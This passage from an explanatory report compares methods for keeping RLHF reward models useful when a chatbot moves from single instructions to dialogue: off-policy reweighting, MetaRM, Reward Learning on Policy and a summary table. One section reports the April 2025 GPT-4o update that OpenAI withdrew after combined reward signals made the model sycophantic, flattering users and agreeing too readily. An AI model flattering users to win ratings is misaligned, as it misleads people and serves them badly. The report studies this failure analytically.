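| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the 12-point gain appeared when the KL penalty moved and the reward model stayed the same. The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights can vary wildly, so Ackermann and colleagues smoothed them, in part by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for reweighting alone.

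The method also needs the old comparisons and the probability of each reply under the model that generated it. A team that has downloaded only a reward model has neither. Public datasets often mix replies from many models, and the team may not be able to run all of them to get these probabilities.

### Why reweighting cannot cover new situations

The formula above has no term for the prompts because Ackermann and colleagues assume that they stay the same. A move to dialogue breaks this assumption. To correct for it, a developer would have to multiply each weight by

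$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(h)}{P_{\text{old}}(h)},$$

which compares how often a history *h* occurs in the new conversations and in the old data. If a kind of history never occurs in the old data, the denominator is zero and there is no comparison to reweight. No set of weights on single-turn comparisons can reveal whether people prefer the nut-free recipe after a message about an allergy, because nobody made that judgement.

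Reweighting is possible when the old data contains a little dialogue, but it is inefficient. Suppose 100 of 10,000 old comparisons come from dialogue, and the developer wants dialogue to make up 90% of the total weight. Each dialogue comparison then counts 90 times and each of the others about 0.1 times. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative:

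$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx \frac{10{,}000^2}{810{,}000} \approx 123.$$

The reward model would in effect learn from about 123 comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that reflects the same problem, since it grows in proportion to the largest weight. In this case, a few thousand new dialogue comparisons would help much more than any reweighting.

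### Two earlier methods

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) also tried to keep a reward model useful without new labels. In *MetaRM*, they noticed that as training went on, a reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different replies to the same prompt. At each step, their method calculates a temporary change to the weights that would spread these scores apart. It then measures the loss on the original comparisons with the temporary weights and uses the result to update the real ones. This gives more influence to old comparisons that also help separate the new replies.

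Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM on dialogue, using Anthropic's comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On the helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the MetaRM-trained model's replies to the supervised model's 44% of the time after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the drop in the fourth round could be chance, though the rate also fell when GPT-4 was the judge. The team also reports better results than ordinary PPO when they moved to data from Open Assistant's conversations. However, the original reward model had already learned from dialogue, so this was not a move from single instructions to dialogue.

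MetaRM can also widen the spread of scores without making them more accurate. It can push apart the scores of two replies that are equally good, or that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. In the fourth round, the reward-model score kept rising while the win rates fell.

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, build new comparisons from the policy's own replies. In the more successful of their two versions, the policy writes ten replies to an instruction and another model groups them by meaning. If at least half fall into one group, the method labels a reply from that group as preferred and a reply from outside it as rejected. They then retrain the reward model on these pairs and the original human comparisons.

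In human evaluations on single instructions, the method's win rate against a reference model was 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for PPO. The new labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, and the preferred replies were longer on average. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, their own version of the method did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons.

Lang and colleagues did not test the method on dialogue, where it could easily go wrong. If the policy guesses which script the user means and repairs the same one in eight of ten replies, but asks in the other two, the guess becomes the preferred reply. The reward model would then learn from the habit the developer wants to change.

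### When a changed reward makes things worse

These methods make sense only if changing the reward is worth the risk of making the model behave worse. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a post that May, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

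OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Such changes can still favor flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest criticism of a user's business plan 0.3 above a flattering reply, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 above the honest one. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest reply 0.1 ahead, but adding both puts the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, the same small gap that made compliments common in the earlier example.

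This was OpenAI's early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The case also concerns signals added to an existing reward, not a reward model retrained on careful comparisons. But the ratings did come from real conversations, so the case is a reason not to assume that any feedback from dialogue will improve the reward, since users can rate a reply highly because it pleases them, even if it serves them badly.

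A developer who changes the reward should therefore test all the changes together as well as one at a time, and have people read the resulting conversations. The retraining by Baldo and colleagues showed that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough.

### Matching the method to the shift

The table lists what each option can address and what it needs. The last column shows whether the published tests described here used dialogue. None of those tests started from a reward model trained only on single instructions.

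| Option | Shift it addresses | Data it needs | Tested on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on public comparisons, then dialogue training | New task with few labels | Public comparisons and some dialogue comparisons | Saving not measured |
| Mixing old and new comparisons | Loss of single-turn accuracy during retraining | Both sets of comparisons | Yes, mixed with summaries |
| Repeated collection from the latest policy | New replies, and new histories if annotators hold conversations | Regular human comparisons | Yes |
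| DIAL | New kinds of text to which the old preferences still apply | Old comparisons and unlabelled new text | No |
| Off-policy correction | New replies to the same prompts | Old comparisons and the probabilities of their replies | No |
| MetaRM | Scores that no longer separate the policy's replies | Old comparisons and unlabelled replies | Yes |
| Reward Learning on Policy | New replies to the same kinds of prompt | Old comparisons and several replies per prompt | No |
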